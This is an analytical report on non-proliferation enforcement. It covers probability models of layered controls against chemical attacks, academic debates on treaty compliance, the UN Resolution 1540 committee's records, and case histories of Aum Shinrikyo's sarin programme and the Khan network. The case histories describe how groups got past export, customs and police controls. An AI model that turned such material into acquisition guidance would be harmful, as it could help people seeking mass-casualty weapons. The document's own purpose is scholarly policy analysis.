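States also differ in how well they enforce the rules. Suppose 180 of them have a failure rate of 0.1% and ten have a rate of 10%. The chance that at least one state fails is 71%, and perfect enforcement in those ten states alone would cut it to 16%. A smuggler who knows the market will choose one of the ten. The average compliance score can therefore be high while the system remains easy to get through. A donor with a limited budget would do better to find and help the worst ports than to help every country equally.

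### Several scarce inputs

When an attack requires several steps, controls that are weak individually can together stop most attempts. Suppose a chemical attack requires a workable method, a precursor, equipment, successful production and a means of dispersal. If each step independently fails half the time, a group completes all five in about 3% of its attempts (0.5^5).

A step no longer protects anyone once a freely copied file can complete it. If an open-weight model supplies the method, four steps remain and the success rate doubles to about 6%. If the model also helps with equipment and production, raising the group's chance of passing each of those steps to 70%, the success rate reaches about 12%. The remaining physical controls still stop most attempts, but at 6% a group that can keep trying would need 11 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, down from 22 at 3%.

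Here the independence assumption makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a rich and skilled group does better at every step. Suppose half of all groups pass each step 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attempts now succeed, nearly all of them by the capable groups. One corrupt official or well-connected supplier may also provide several inputs at once. But links between steps can help the defence too, since a suspicious purchase at one step can lead the police to the rest of the plot.

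A step is also easier to pass when there is more than one route through it. If a group can try two routes at each step and each route independently fails half the time, it gets past the step 75% of the time and completes all five steps in 24% of attempts. Enforcers therefore look for chokepoints, which are steps with only one route.

For nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material is an unusually good step to guard because it is slow and hard to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) contrasts it with the later step of turning the material into a weapon, a small activity that a state could carry out quickly at many military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors therefore achieve far more for the same effort by watching the production plants. Much of the work on biological weapons can take place in ordinary laboratories, so it is harder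 to say which step to guard.

### Unable or unwilling

These calculations take each state's failure rate as given. Political scientists and lawyers disagree about why states fail, and the explanation affects the remedy.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to break their treaties. More often, they fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take time. Scholars call this the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage through clarification, assistance and persuasion.

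Their point about capacity applies especially to rules on private conduct. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not holding one, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to regulate power companies and drivers, which takes legislation, technical staff and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it restricts. An expert group found that most of the non-reporting states were developing countries, and that these generally could not report without technical help. Rich states have trouble too. Inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest.

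Resolution 1540 fits this account well because its wording is vague and it places demands on small administrations. If the managerial school is right, the Council should focus on model laws, training and equipment, and give states time to comply.

Two parts of the argument are harder to apply here. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties with a speed limit, which works tolerably well even though most drivers exceed it by a little. An "acceptable" level of compliance is harder to define when a single shipment can be enough for an attack. They expect security treaties to demand stricter compliance, but note that even the treaty limiting missile defences survived after the Soviet Union built a large radar in open breach of it. They also expect states to comply partly because states consent to treaties and discover their interests while negotiating them, but most governments had no such role in Resolution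 1540. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general propensity to comply is a working assumption that nobody can verify empirically.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is usually high, but argue that this may be because states avoid treaties they would be tempted to break. They illustrate this with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music.

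Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a number of periods. In their example, a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but no punishment, even a permanent end to cooperation, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. To deter cheating, the punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it could gain by cheating, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the other side.

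Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based missiles at roughly their existing number. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s made deep cuts, and members repeatedly violated it. Japan broke its rules systematically and often secretly, which neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity can explain. When governments deepened their trade commitments in the Uruguay Round, they also made it much easier to retaliate against violators. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War do not fit this pattern, because they made large cuts without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was collapsing. That explanation is plausible, but it also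 conveniently sets aside the best counterexamples.

On this view, the 185 first reports to the 1540 committee are poor evidence of success, because most governments can write a report without changing much. The depth of the resolution also varies by country. A state that already licensed its exports in 2004 had little to change, while a trading hub that makes its money by clearing cargo quickly has to give up some of that business. The resolution sets no penalty for inaction, so unless a major trading partner imposes one, the penalty F in the deterrence formula is close to zero for such a hub, much as it is for a group that doesn't fear prison.

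The two schools also disagree about whether exposure alone is enough to deter cheating. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing elsewhere that likely discovery deters a violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because it reduces the expected benefit. The formula only partly supports this, because if F is zero and an attempt takes no resources, a violator still gains on average unless detection is certain. Publicity may raise F above zero by damaging a government's reputation, but some governments mind this much less than others.

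The orchestra argument assumes that states choose their own rules, so it needs adjusting for a rule that the Council imposed on most of them. But the vague wording lets each government decide how much the rule requires of it, so the same problem returns when governments interpret the rule. The managerial account seems right about poor states with few officials, because hardly any government wants a terrorist group to have nerve agent and there is little to punish. It is much less convincing about a wealthy port that has the staff to open containers but chooses not to. Training would not change that port's behaviour, but the threat of losing access to American banks might.

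### Why states resist inspection

Better monitoring raises p for governments as well as for smugglers, so it may seem odd that states so often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman explain the refusals with a model of bargaining between two states, one of which might arm in secret. In each period its attempt succeeds with probability λ and costs k. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. Let G be the advantage of being newly armed over being punished, and S the value that a deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of conflict, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal can hold if:

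[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it, either because the cheating is detected or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With illustrative values of G = 20, S = 5 and k = 0.2, and a 10% chance of success per period, the monitor has to detect at least 29% of the failed attempts. A state that could build the weapon faster has to be watched more closely. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the requirement rises to 70%.

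Spies and satellites alone are sometimes enough to detect whether a state is arming. Where they are not, the suspected state has to let inspectors in. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But they may also learn where the air defences are or how loyal the officers seem, and the other side could use this in a war. Monitoring therefore has a minimum, below which a state gains by cheating, and a maximum, above which the inspected state is no longer safe. No deal will work if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

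Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections never became thorough enough to reassure the United States, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between transparency and security. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify limits on medium-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them in its own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Another solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports only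 whether the state has complied, but both sides have to trust it. The United States reportedly used the UN inspectorate in Iraq to gather intelligence, which gives other governments a reason to doubt that an inspectorate will report only on compliance.

The model includes two rival governments but no terrorists. Under a rule like Resolution 1540, the inspected state usually has no wish to arm terrorists, so it is less tempted to cheat than in an arms race. But it may still have something to hide. An honest inspection of a pathogen store would record which doors do not lock and when the guards change shifts, and a thief could use that information as easily as a foreign army could. So even a well-meaning government has a reason to prefer self-reporting, and the resolution's lack of inspections probably has more than one cause.

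### Nuclear technology and AI compared

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they would learn, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses share a development path, how states deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it increases as the technology becomes cheaper and more versatile. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

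They applied the two variables to 24 weapons technologies. Because some technologies changed over time, this gave 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Expected difficulty | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | Little difficulty with monitoring | 2, including long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Indistinguishable, niche | Close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology |
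| Distinguishable, highly integrated | Inspection risky, but often unnecessary | 16, including warships and aircraft |
| Indistinguishable, highly integrated | Close inspection needed, and too risky to accept | 5, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because of its verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons were in the same category in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States had no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose information that would create "an unacceptable risk".

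Nuclear technology is niche, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so governments concluded in the 1950s and 1960s that they would need inspectors inside. They could accept this because a visit to a power station reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal reactor technology, but they did not raise wider risks to their security. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the IAEA's system depends on nuclear technology being niche, a condition that a new agency for another field could not simply copy.

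They expect AI to combine both difficulties. Inspectors probably won't be able to tell a military system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and armies and businesses will use the same methods throughout their operations. Governments would therefore refuse the access that verification requires.

This forecast rests on limited evidence. Vaynman and Volpe extrapolated it from a pattern in five other episodes. They did not code AI as a case, and they left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, such as microprocessors. The two variables are also hard to separate from changes in surveillance. For example, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in the 1960s but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of military missiles into silos, which made them look different from space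 rockets. Both explanations may be partly right. Politics matters as well, and Vaynman and Volpe say they describe the effect of technology with other things equal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

The forecast also concerns limits on what states themselves may have, whereas a rule against the spread of AI capabilities to private groups would let governments keep their own systems, so they would have less reason to cheat. The same two difficulties would still arise in another form. The operator of a hosted model would have to tell harmful requests from innocent ones that read the same. An inspector checking whether a developer guards its weights properly would learn how to steal them, and might also see trade secrets. Narrower checks could avoid this, as the missile sensor did, if the treaty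 were designed to allow them.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead of possession, since other states can observe an attack more easily than a capability. They acknowledge that states would then respond only after the damage is done. Such a rule could deter a government or a company that fears retaliation. It would do little to deter a group with an F close to zero. Stopping such a group depends on whether someone in the chain refuses to supply it before it attacks.

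## What compliance records and statistical studies show

A seller or customs officer can more easily refuse a suspicious order when national law requires it. The largest record of which states have such laws comes from the reports they send to the 1540 committee.

States were slow to report at first. *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (Weiner, Braun and colleagues, 2007), a Stanford University assessment, found that 129 states had reported by May 2006, 19 months after the deadline. Only seven more did so in the following 15 months. By the 2016 review, 91% of states had reported, according to the United Nations. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counts 185 states that have filed a first report and eight that never have.

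Those eight may matter less than they seem to because, as Weiner and colleagues point out, some non-reporting states pose little risk of proliferation. The more worrying problem is that many states send little after their first report. The committee had received 539 reports by August 2025, so the 185 reporting states had filed an average of fewer than two follow-ups each in about two decades. Only two states sent additional information between the briefings of March 2024 and August 2025.

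Other signs of engagement are also weak. By August 2025, 156 states had named an official contact for the resolution, but only 39 had ever submitted a plan for carrying it out. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached the contacts of 105 states and received 34 replies. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role. Those who did not reply may well have been even less engaged.

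### How the committee codes a law

The committee's experts keep a matrix for every UN member, including those that have never reported, with separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They mark a field when they find a relevant national measure and enter a question mark when it is unclear whether a measure meets the obligation. Before the 2016 review, the committee went through all 193 matrices, sent them to the states for comment and approved the final versions, according to the United Nations' *CR June Consultation Background Paper* (2016).

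The committee's global implementation rate is then a simple fraction:

Implementation rate = fields with a recorded measure / all fields

If a country passes one law against brokering that covers all three kinds of weapon, the experts can mark three fields in the matrix, even if the country's licensing office has no staff. The matrix has columns for enforcement, but these mainly record the penalties and agencies that the law provides for. A country can therefore have a full enforcement column without ever having inspected a container or prosecuted a broker.

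The fraction also gives every field the same weight. Suppose two countries each have measures in 90 of 100 fields, but one is landlocked and lacks rules on shipping, while the other has a huge port and lacks controls on transit and re-export. Both score 90%, though the second would be much more useful to a smuggler. The committee presents the matrix as an aid to implementation, not as a test of compliance.

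### What the reviews found

The committee has completed three comprehensive reviews. The first, in 2009, centred on an open meeting with states and international organisations. The review found that states had adopted more measures than in 2006 but still had much to do.

The 2016 review found that recorded measures had risen by 7% worldwide over five years, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016). The largest increases were in states that had started with lower rates. The review also found more legally binding measures but, as the United Nations (2016) reported, a lack of progress on securing materials. This difference is understandable, because a parliament can pass a prohibition once, while a laboratory has to pay for guards, locks and stocktaking every year.

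Compliance records also show that states have generally built more complete controls on nuclear and chemical items than on biological ones, for which no body like the IAEA or the OPCW presses them to act.

In the third review, completed in late 2022, the committee found that implementation had grown by about 6% since 2016, to 56%. The Stimson Center (2024) stresses that this figure is a count of completed fields and does not reflect how thorough or effective the measures are. If the 6% means percentage points, the rate was about 50% in 2016 and rose by roughly one point a year. At that pace, states would need another 44 years to fill the matrix. This estimate is rough because some fields matter little to small states and the remaining laws may be the hardest to pass.

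Some of the increase may also come from better record-keeping. When experts re-read a state's laws, they can find measures they missed the first time, which raises the rate even if the state has passed no new laws. States with low scores have the most empty fields to fill in this way. The reviews are good evidence that more laws are on record, and probably that more exist, but they don't show that officials are more likely to catch a forged certificate.

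### Attempts to measure practice

Weiner and colleagues saw this problem in 2007. They recommended that the committee ask what states were doing to apply their laws, and drew up an extensive set of questions. An appendix summarised what 37 states had already reported on those points. Weiner and colleagues also warned of "reporting fatigue" and proposed different questions for different countries, based on the risks in each.

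Their report partly defends self-reporting, because once a government has described its laws to the committee, others can hold the government to those laws and donors can better see what help it needs. But the report also recommends that the committee accept information from businesses, non-governmental organisations and individuals. That would have given the committee a way to learn about laws that were not being enforced, for example at a port where inspectors never came to work.

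A risk-based assessment from 2006 concentrated on 84 states with capabilities or trade relevant to these weapons, such as nuclear facilities, high-containment laboratories or major ports. It selected the obligations that mattered most for each state and found that the vast majority of states had few of them in place. This is a better way to set priorities than a global average, because a missing transit law matters more in a shipping hub. But the assessment drew on the same kind of paper record as the committee, so it improved the weighting more than the evidence. It is also twenty years old, and many of those states have passed laws since.

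The Peddling Peril Index covers more of what countries do in practice. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, first produced it in 2017 and has updated it roughly every two years. It ranks about 200 countries and territories under five headings: international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor and detect trade, ability to prevent proliferation financing, and adequacy of enforcement. Analysts award points based on public indicators, deduct points for certain bad signs, and weight the headings. Enforcement and financing count for more than treaty membership.

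Such weights can decide a country's rank. If country A scores 80 for legislation and 40 for enforcement, and country B scores 50 and 60, A leads by 60 to 55 with equal weights. If enforcement counts double, B leads by 57 to 53. There is a good case for giving enforcement more weight, but no data show how much more.

The index is useful for finding trading hubs whose laws are much stronger than their institutions. It is less useful for estimating how often illicit shipments get through, because nobody knows the true number to compare it with. Known cases are a poor substitute for that number because they tend to come from countries that make the goods smugglers want and have investigators to look for smuggling. A country with strong controls may therefore have more known cases than one with weak controls.

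### The committee in 2026

The committee is now short of people to improve these records. At the annual briefing on 16 March 2026, the United States spoke as president of the Council because the members had not yet agreed on a chair for the committee. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes that only six of the nine expert posts were filled. If the work were divided evenly, each expert would follow about 32 countries, compared with 21 if all nine posts were filled.

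The dispute between the United States and Russia over how freely the experts may work also goes back years. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* reports that when the Council renewed the mandate in 2022, the American representative complained that one unnamed member had blocked tools that would have helped the committee and its experts.

Technical help has been slow too. In June 2025 the committee listed 33 requests for help, from 24 states, that it might match with a donor. States submitted four such requests in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025. The Stimson Center reports that states find it difficult to get help through this channel, which suggests that some have stopped asking, though low demand could also mean that most states have what they need.

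The committee must complete another comprehensive review by December 2027 and one more before its mandate ends in November 2032. UNODA reports that many Council members used the March briefing to call for prompt appointments of chairs and experts. China raised AI, gene editing and synthetic biology as new proliferation risks, but in the same statement opposed the "abuse of export controls", according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). Export controls are the main tool that other governments would use to control these technologies.

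### The end of the North Korea panel

From 2009, a much more independent panel of experts monitored the Council's sanctions on North Korea. It investigated violations and published reports that named ships, companies and middlemen. Its recent work had included investigating alleged arms transfers from North Korea to Russia. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

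The sanctions themselves stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia's veto ended the monitoring because the panel's mandate had an end date and needed a resolution to renew it. If the Council had created the panel without an end date, Russia would have needed a resolution to close it, and any of those three states could have vetoed that.

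Such a mandate would be harder to negotiate, because governments may accept a monitor partly because they expect that they can review or end it. But an expiry date gives each permanent member a chance to stop an investigation of its own conduct or that of a partner. The 1540 committee faces this risk in 2032, when the committee and its experts would need another vote to continue. The duties in the resolution would remain in force without one.

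Other monitors have partly replaced the panel. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. At a Council meeting in 2026, James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a research organisation, showed satellite images of ships apparently loading banned cargo in North Korea and described a continuing pattern of violations, according to Ta Nea's *Στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ τα πυρηνικά της Β. Κορέας* (2026). The United States asked the Council to restore the panel, while China and Russia favoured looser restrictions.

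Violations can therefore still be detected without the UN panel, but its closure removed a source whose findings carried the Council's authority and whose inquiries UN members were supposed to assist. Russia can dismiss a report by a coalition of its rivals more easily than one by the panel. The effect of the closure is also hard to measure, because a fall in reported violations could mean either that smuggling has declined or that fewer people have access to the evidence.

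### Does capacity or interest explain export controls?

Records of this kind show where laws are missing, but the remedy depends on why they are missing. The managerial school expects countries that lack administrative capacity to fall behind, while its critics expect governments to neglect rules that conflict with their interests. Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth tested these explanations in *Complying by Denying* (2011). They compared how developed export controls were in about thirty countries with measures of each country's capacity and interests, and found that capacity was the better predictor.

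This supports spending money on model laws, training and licensing staff, but thirty countries are a small sample for separating causes that tend to occur together. Rich states usually have better officials, more industry in sensitive sectors and closer ties with governments that promote export controls. If a wealthy exporter adopts strict rules, American pressure, its tax revenue and its wish to avoid scandal may all have contributed. Researchers cannot easily measure how much each contributed by comparing countries at a single point in time.

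There is also a selection problem, because researchers can assess a country's controls in detail only if enough information exists, which is more likely for established suppliers and countries that have received foreign help. Researchers are most likely to miss secretive trading hubs that publish no licensing data, which are the places that matter most to smugglers. The outcome also includes the adoption of laws and procedures, which may depend more on capacity than on willingness. Enforcing a licence requirement against a profitable local company could depend much more on political interest.

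### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain its members?

Statistical studies of nuclear weapons have more data to draw on, because researchers can code whether nearly every state was seeking a weapon in each year. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never sought one. This alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrains them, because states may join only the treaties they would keep anyway, as Downs and colleagues argued.

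Fuhrmann and Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated governments' underlying preferences from their records of joining treaties, then used those estimates to compare members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that seemed about equally willing to accept such commitments. Ratification was still associated with a significantly lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

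This is much better evidence than the raw record, and it counts against the view that only states with no interest in the bomb join the treaty. But the adjustment is only as good as the estimate of preferences. A country's record on other treaties may not reflect its leader's private decision about nuclear weapons. If that decision affects both ratification and the start of a programme, some of the treaty's apparent effect is due to the decision.

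The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, because nuclear weapons programmes are rare. Fewer than two dozen states have ever seriously pursued one, so researchers' thousands of annual observations include very few programme starts. If non-members started two programmes in a hundred years of observation and members started one, membership would appear to halve the risk, but one more programme among the members would erase the difference.

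The compliance record includes Iraq and Libya, which both sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty. The treaty can reduce the number of such programmes without stopping all of them. Having fewer programmes helps indirectly against nuclear terrorism, since each one that a state never starts means one less stock of fissile material to steal from. The statistical result does not show whether the treaty makes existing stocks safer.

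### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions achieve much of their effect by deterring governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. These successes are easy to miss because the sanctions are never imposed. The governments that start programmes anyway are mostly those with little to lose, which can make sanctions look ineffective. North Korea, for example, built weapons despite some of the most severe sanctions ever imposed.

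A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Twenty governments consider a weapons programme. Sixteen depend heavily on American trade or protection and drop the idea, while four isolated governments go ahead. The United States sanctions all four, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25%, even though the threat of sanctions may have stopped sixteen other programmes.

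Miller tested the argument with data on which states started nuclear weapons programmes, how dependent they were on the United States, and whether the threat of sanctions was credible. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat much more credible by tying aid to non-proliferation. After that change, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a programme. American sanctions generally failed to stop programmes that were already under way. Miller also examined Taiwan, which relied on American protection and gave up its nuclear weapons work under American pressure.

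The comparison over time suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered. Dependent states may also have had less reason to want a bomb, because an ally under American protection needs its own deterrent less than an isolated state does. But if that were the whole explanation, dependence should have had a similar effect before the laws changed.

In the same period, however, more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main nuclear suppliers agreed on stricter export guidelines. These changes may have had their greatest effect on the states that also relied on the United States. In the invented example, if twelve of the sixteen dependent governments would have dropped their plans anyway, the threat stopped only four, but the observed success rate would still be 25%. Historical data can show that deterrence probably occurred, but they give a much less reliable count of the programmes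 it prevented.

Miller's finding suggests that sanctions might work against banks, brokers and trading hubs that need the American market, since they resemble the dependent governments in the study. A credible threat to cut them off may make them check their customers before any penalty is imposed. The resemblance is only partial, because a clerk who ignores a strange order is harder to catch than a state that builds an enrichment plant.

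### Why state data cannot settle the matter for terrorists

Researchers who study the Non-Proliferation Treaty can include states that never sought a nuclear weapon in their data, but nobody has a similar list of private groups that considered a nerve agent, learned how hard it would be and chose explosives instead. Without such a list, researchers cannot calculate a success rate or reliably detect deterrence. Statistical estimates from studies of governments also do not transfer to private groups, which have no treaty to ratify and usually no foreign trade to lose.

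The absence of attacks is weak evidence too. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear explosive in the 22 years since the Council adopted Resolution 1540. The chance of 22 years without an attack would be about 10% if the yearly risk were 10%, 32% if it were 5%, and 80% if it were 1%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk. It also doesn't show that the resolution prevented an attack, since no terrorist group had carried one out before 2004 either.

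Counts of foiled attempts can also mislead because enforcement changes how many attempts officials discover. Suppose smugglers make ten attempts in a year and officials discover two. The state then improves its controls, after which smugglers make six attempts a year and officials discover three. Smuggling has fallen by 40%, but recorded cases have risen by 50% because officials now discover half of all attempts instead of a fifth. A government that judged the new controls by its case files would conclude that they had failed.

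## How groups and smuggling networks obtained weapons technology

Case histories can show how a group got past each control, unlike counts of laws or foiled plots. Three cases are unusually well documented: a Japanese sect that made nerve agent, a smuggling network that sold equipment for enriching uranium, and an armed group that captured a university and made chemical weapons there. They differ in what the group wanted, which controls it faced, why those controls failed and what finally stopped it.

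### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and became a sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars campaigning for parliament but won hardly any votes, after which Asahara set out to bring about the end of the world himself. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. A staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), put the sect's assets at more than $1 billion and found that it recruited scientists to develop weapons. The sect tried biological agents first, and when they failed it turned to chemical ones. It also bought a sheep farm in Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there.

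Few controls applied to what Aum bought in Japan. Export licences do not cover sales between companies in the same country, and Aum owned companies that could order chemicals like any other Japanese business. Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but the convention was not yet in force and no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin. *Tokyo terror and chemical arms control* (1995), published the month after the subway attack, points out that the convention would have obliged all 159 signatories to have laws that let police act before an attack.

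The sect did run into controls abroad. In September 1993 Australian customs officers searched Asahara and his followers because of their excess baggage, found acid in containers marked as hand soap, and seized the chemicals. A court fined two members about $1,750 each, in total less than 1% of the roughly $400,000 the sect had paid for the farm. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the sect then had its Australian estate agent and geologist buy replacements from wholesalers for cash. Visa checks hindered the sect more. In October the immigration department, acting on police information, refused to let Asahara return, though two other members got visas and stayed until April 1994.

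In the United States, whether the sect got what it wanted depended on the seller. Its New York office tried to buy a laser measuring system for about $103,000 from Zygo, a Connecticut manufacturer. Zygo became suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale fell through. Another company sold the sect about $32,000 of air-filter material, and a third sold it chemistry software. American rules restricted exports of some of the more advanced software to countries such as China, but not to Japan, so they could not stop a dangerous group in a trusted country from buying it.

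### Tacit knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo's money and purchases took it further in chemistry than in biology. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed key members of the sect, some of them on death row, and attributed much of the difference to tacit knowledge. This is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced microbiologist may notice that a culture has gone wrong when a beginner using the same manual would not.

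Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's chief biologist was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. Aum could also easily get the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market.

Aum's biological programme produced tonnes of material, and the sect released some of it in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks the sect probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium it tried to use. It had avoided ordering from legitimate culture collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order. If so, suppliers' ordinary record-keeping worked as a control even without a ban, because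 it pushed the sect towards worse sources.

A lack of tacit knowledge does not fully explain why Aum's biological programme failed. Bleek blames the sect's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and lists several other obstacles that would probably have defeated it even with the right bacteria. Because several causes were each probably enough to make the programme fail, nobody can say how much any one contributed. The chemical programme was only partly successful. It produced several agents, but only sarin caused mass casualties. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate inquiry that the subway attack could have killed tens of thousands if Aum had not made mistakes in preparing and releasing the sarin.

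### Police action before and after the Tokyo attack

Police had reasons to investigate Aum for more than five years before the subway attack. In 1989 families complained that it kidnapped and assaulted recruits, and that November its members murdered a lawyer who represented its opponents, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack.

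In June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to injure three judges who were about to rule against it. The attack killed seven people. Suspicion fell on a local man who kept chemicals at home. Two weeks later, police went to Aum's main compound to investigate a smell, but left when the sect refused to let them in. A soil sample taken near one of the sect's buildings that November contained a breakdown product of sarin.

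The police's failure to act was partly due to legal limits. A 1951 law protecting religious freedom made it difficult in practice for the government to oversee religious groups, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*, and local police had limited powers over crimes that crossed prefectural borders. But murder and kidnapping were already crimes, so police had grounds for a search without a ban on sarin. A ban would have added one more, but its absence explains less than their failure to use the grounds they had.

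Even small police actions disrupted Aum's weapons programmes. In 1990 police arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant there. The sect expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. After a police visit in July 1994, it destroyed the truck it had used in the Matsumoto attack. The Danzig study calls the police pursuit "remarkably lax", yet concludes that intermittent enforcement made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times.

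Enforcement can also provoke an attack if it comes after a group has acquired a weapon. In 1990, when Aum had no working weapon, fear of a raid led the sect to dismantle its plants. By March 1995 it had sarin, and its leaders learned that police planned to raid them. Evidence obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests that they attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation.

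The attack on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 sought medical care, according to *Marking 30 Years since the Tokyo Subway Attack* (Ahmed, 2025). By early September, police had carried out over 500 raids and arrested 398 followers. A court ordered the organisation to disband, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018.

*Chemical Weapons*, a page by Japan's economy ministry (METI), explains that Japan enacted a law against chemical weapons sixteen days after the attack and brought its provisions on sarin and similar chemicals into effect a month later, without waiting for the convention. A separate act on sarin followed the same year. Japan could probably act this quickly because it needed most of the first law anyway to ratify the convention.

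A December 1999 law went further, requiring Aum to submit a list of its members and financial reports on affiliated companies and allowing officials to enter its premises, according to CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*. Reporting duties and inspections usually apply to states or licensed plants, but Japan imposed both directly on a non-state group. It could do so because the sect was notorious and still had known addresses, unlike a clandestine cell.

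### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold other governments the means to start their own. In the 1970s he had worked for a contractor in the Netherlands and taken home designs for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Iran became a customer in about 1987 and Libya about ten years later. Libya also bought blueprints for a weapon, and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology.

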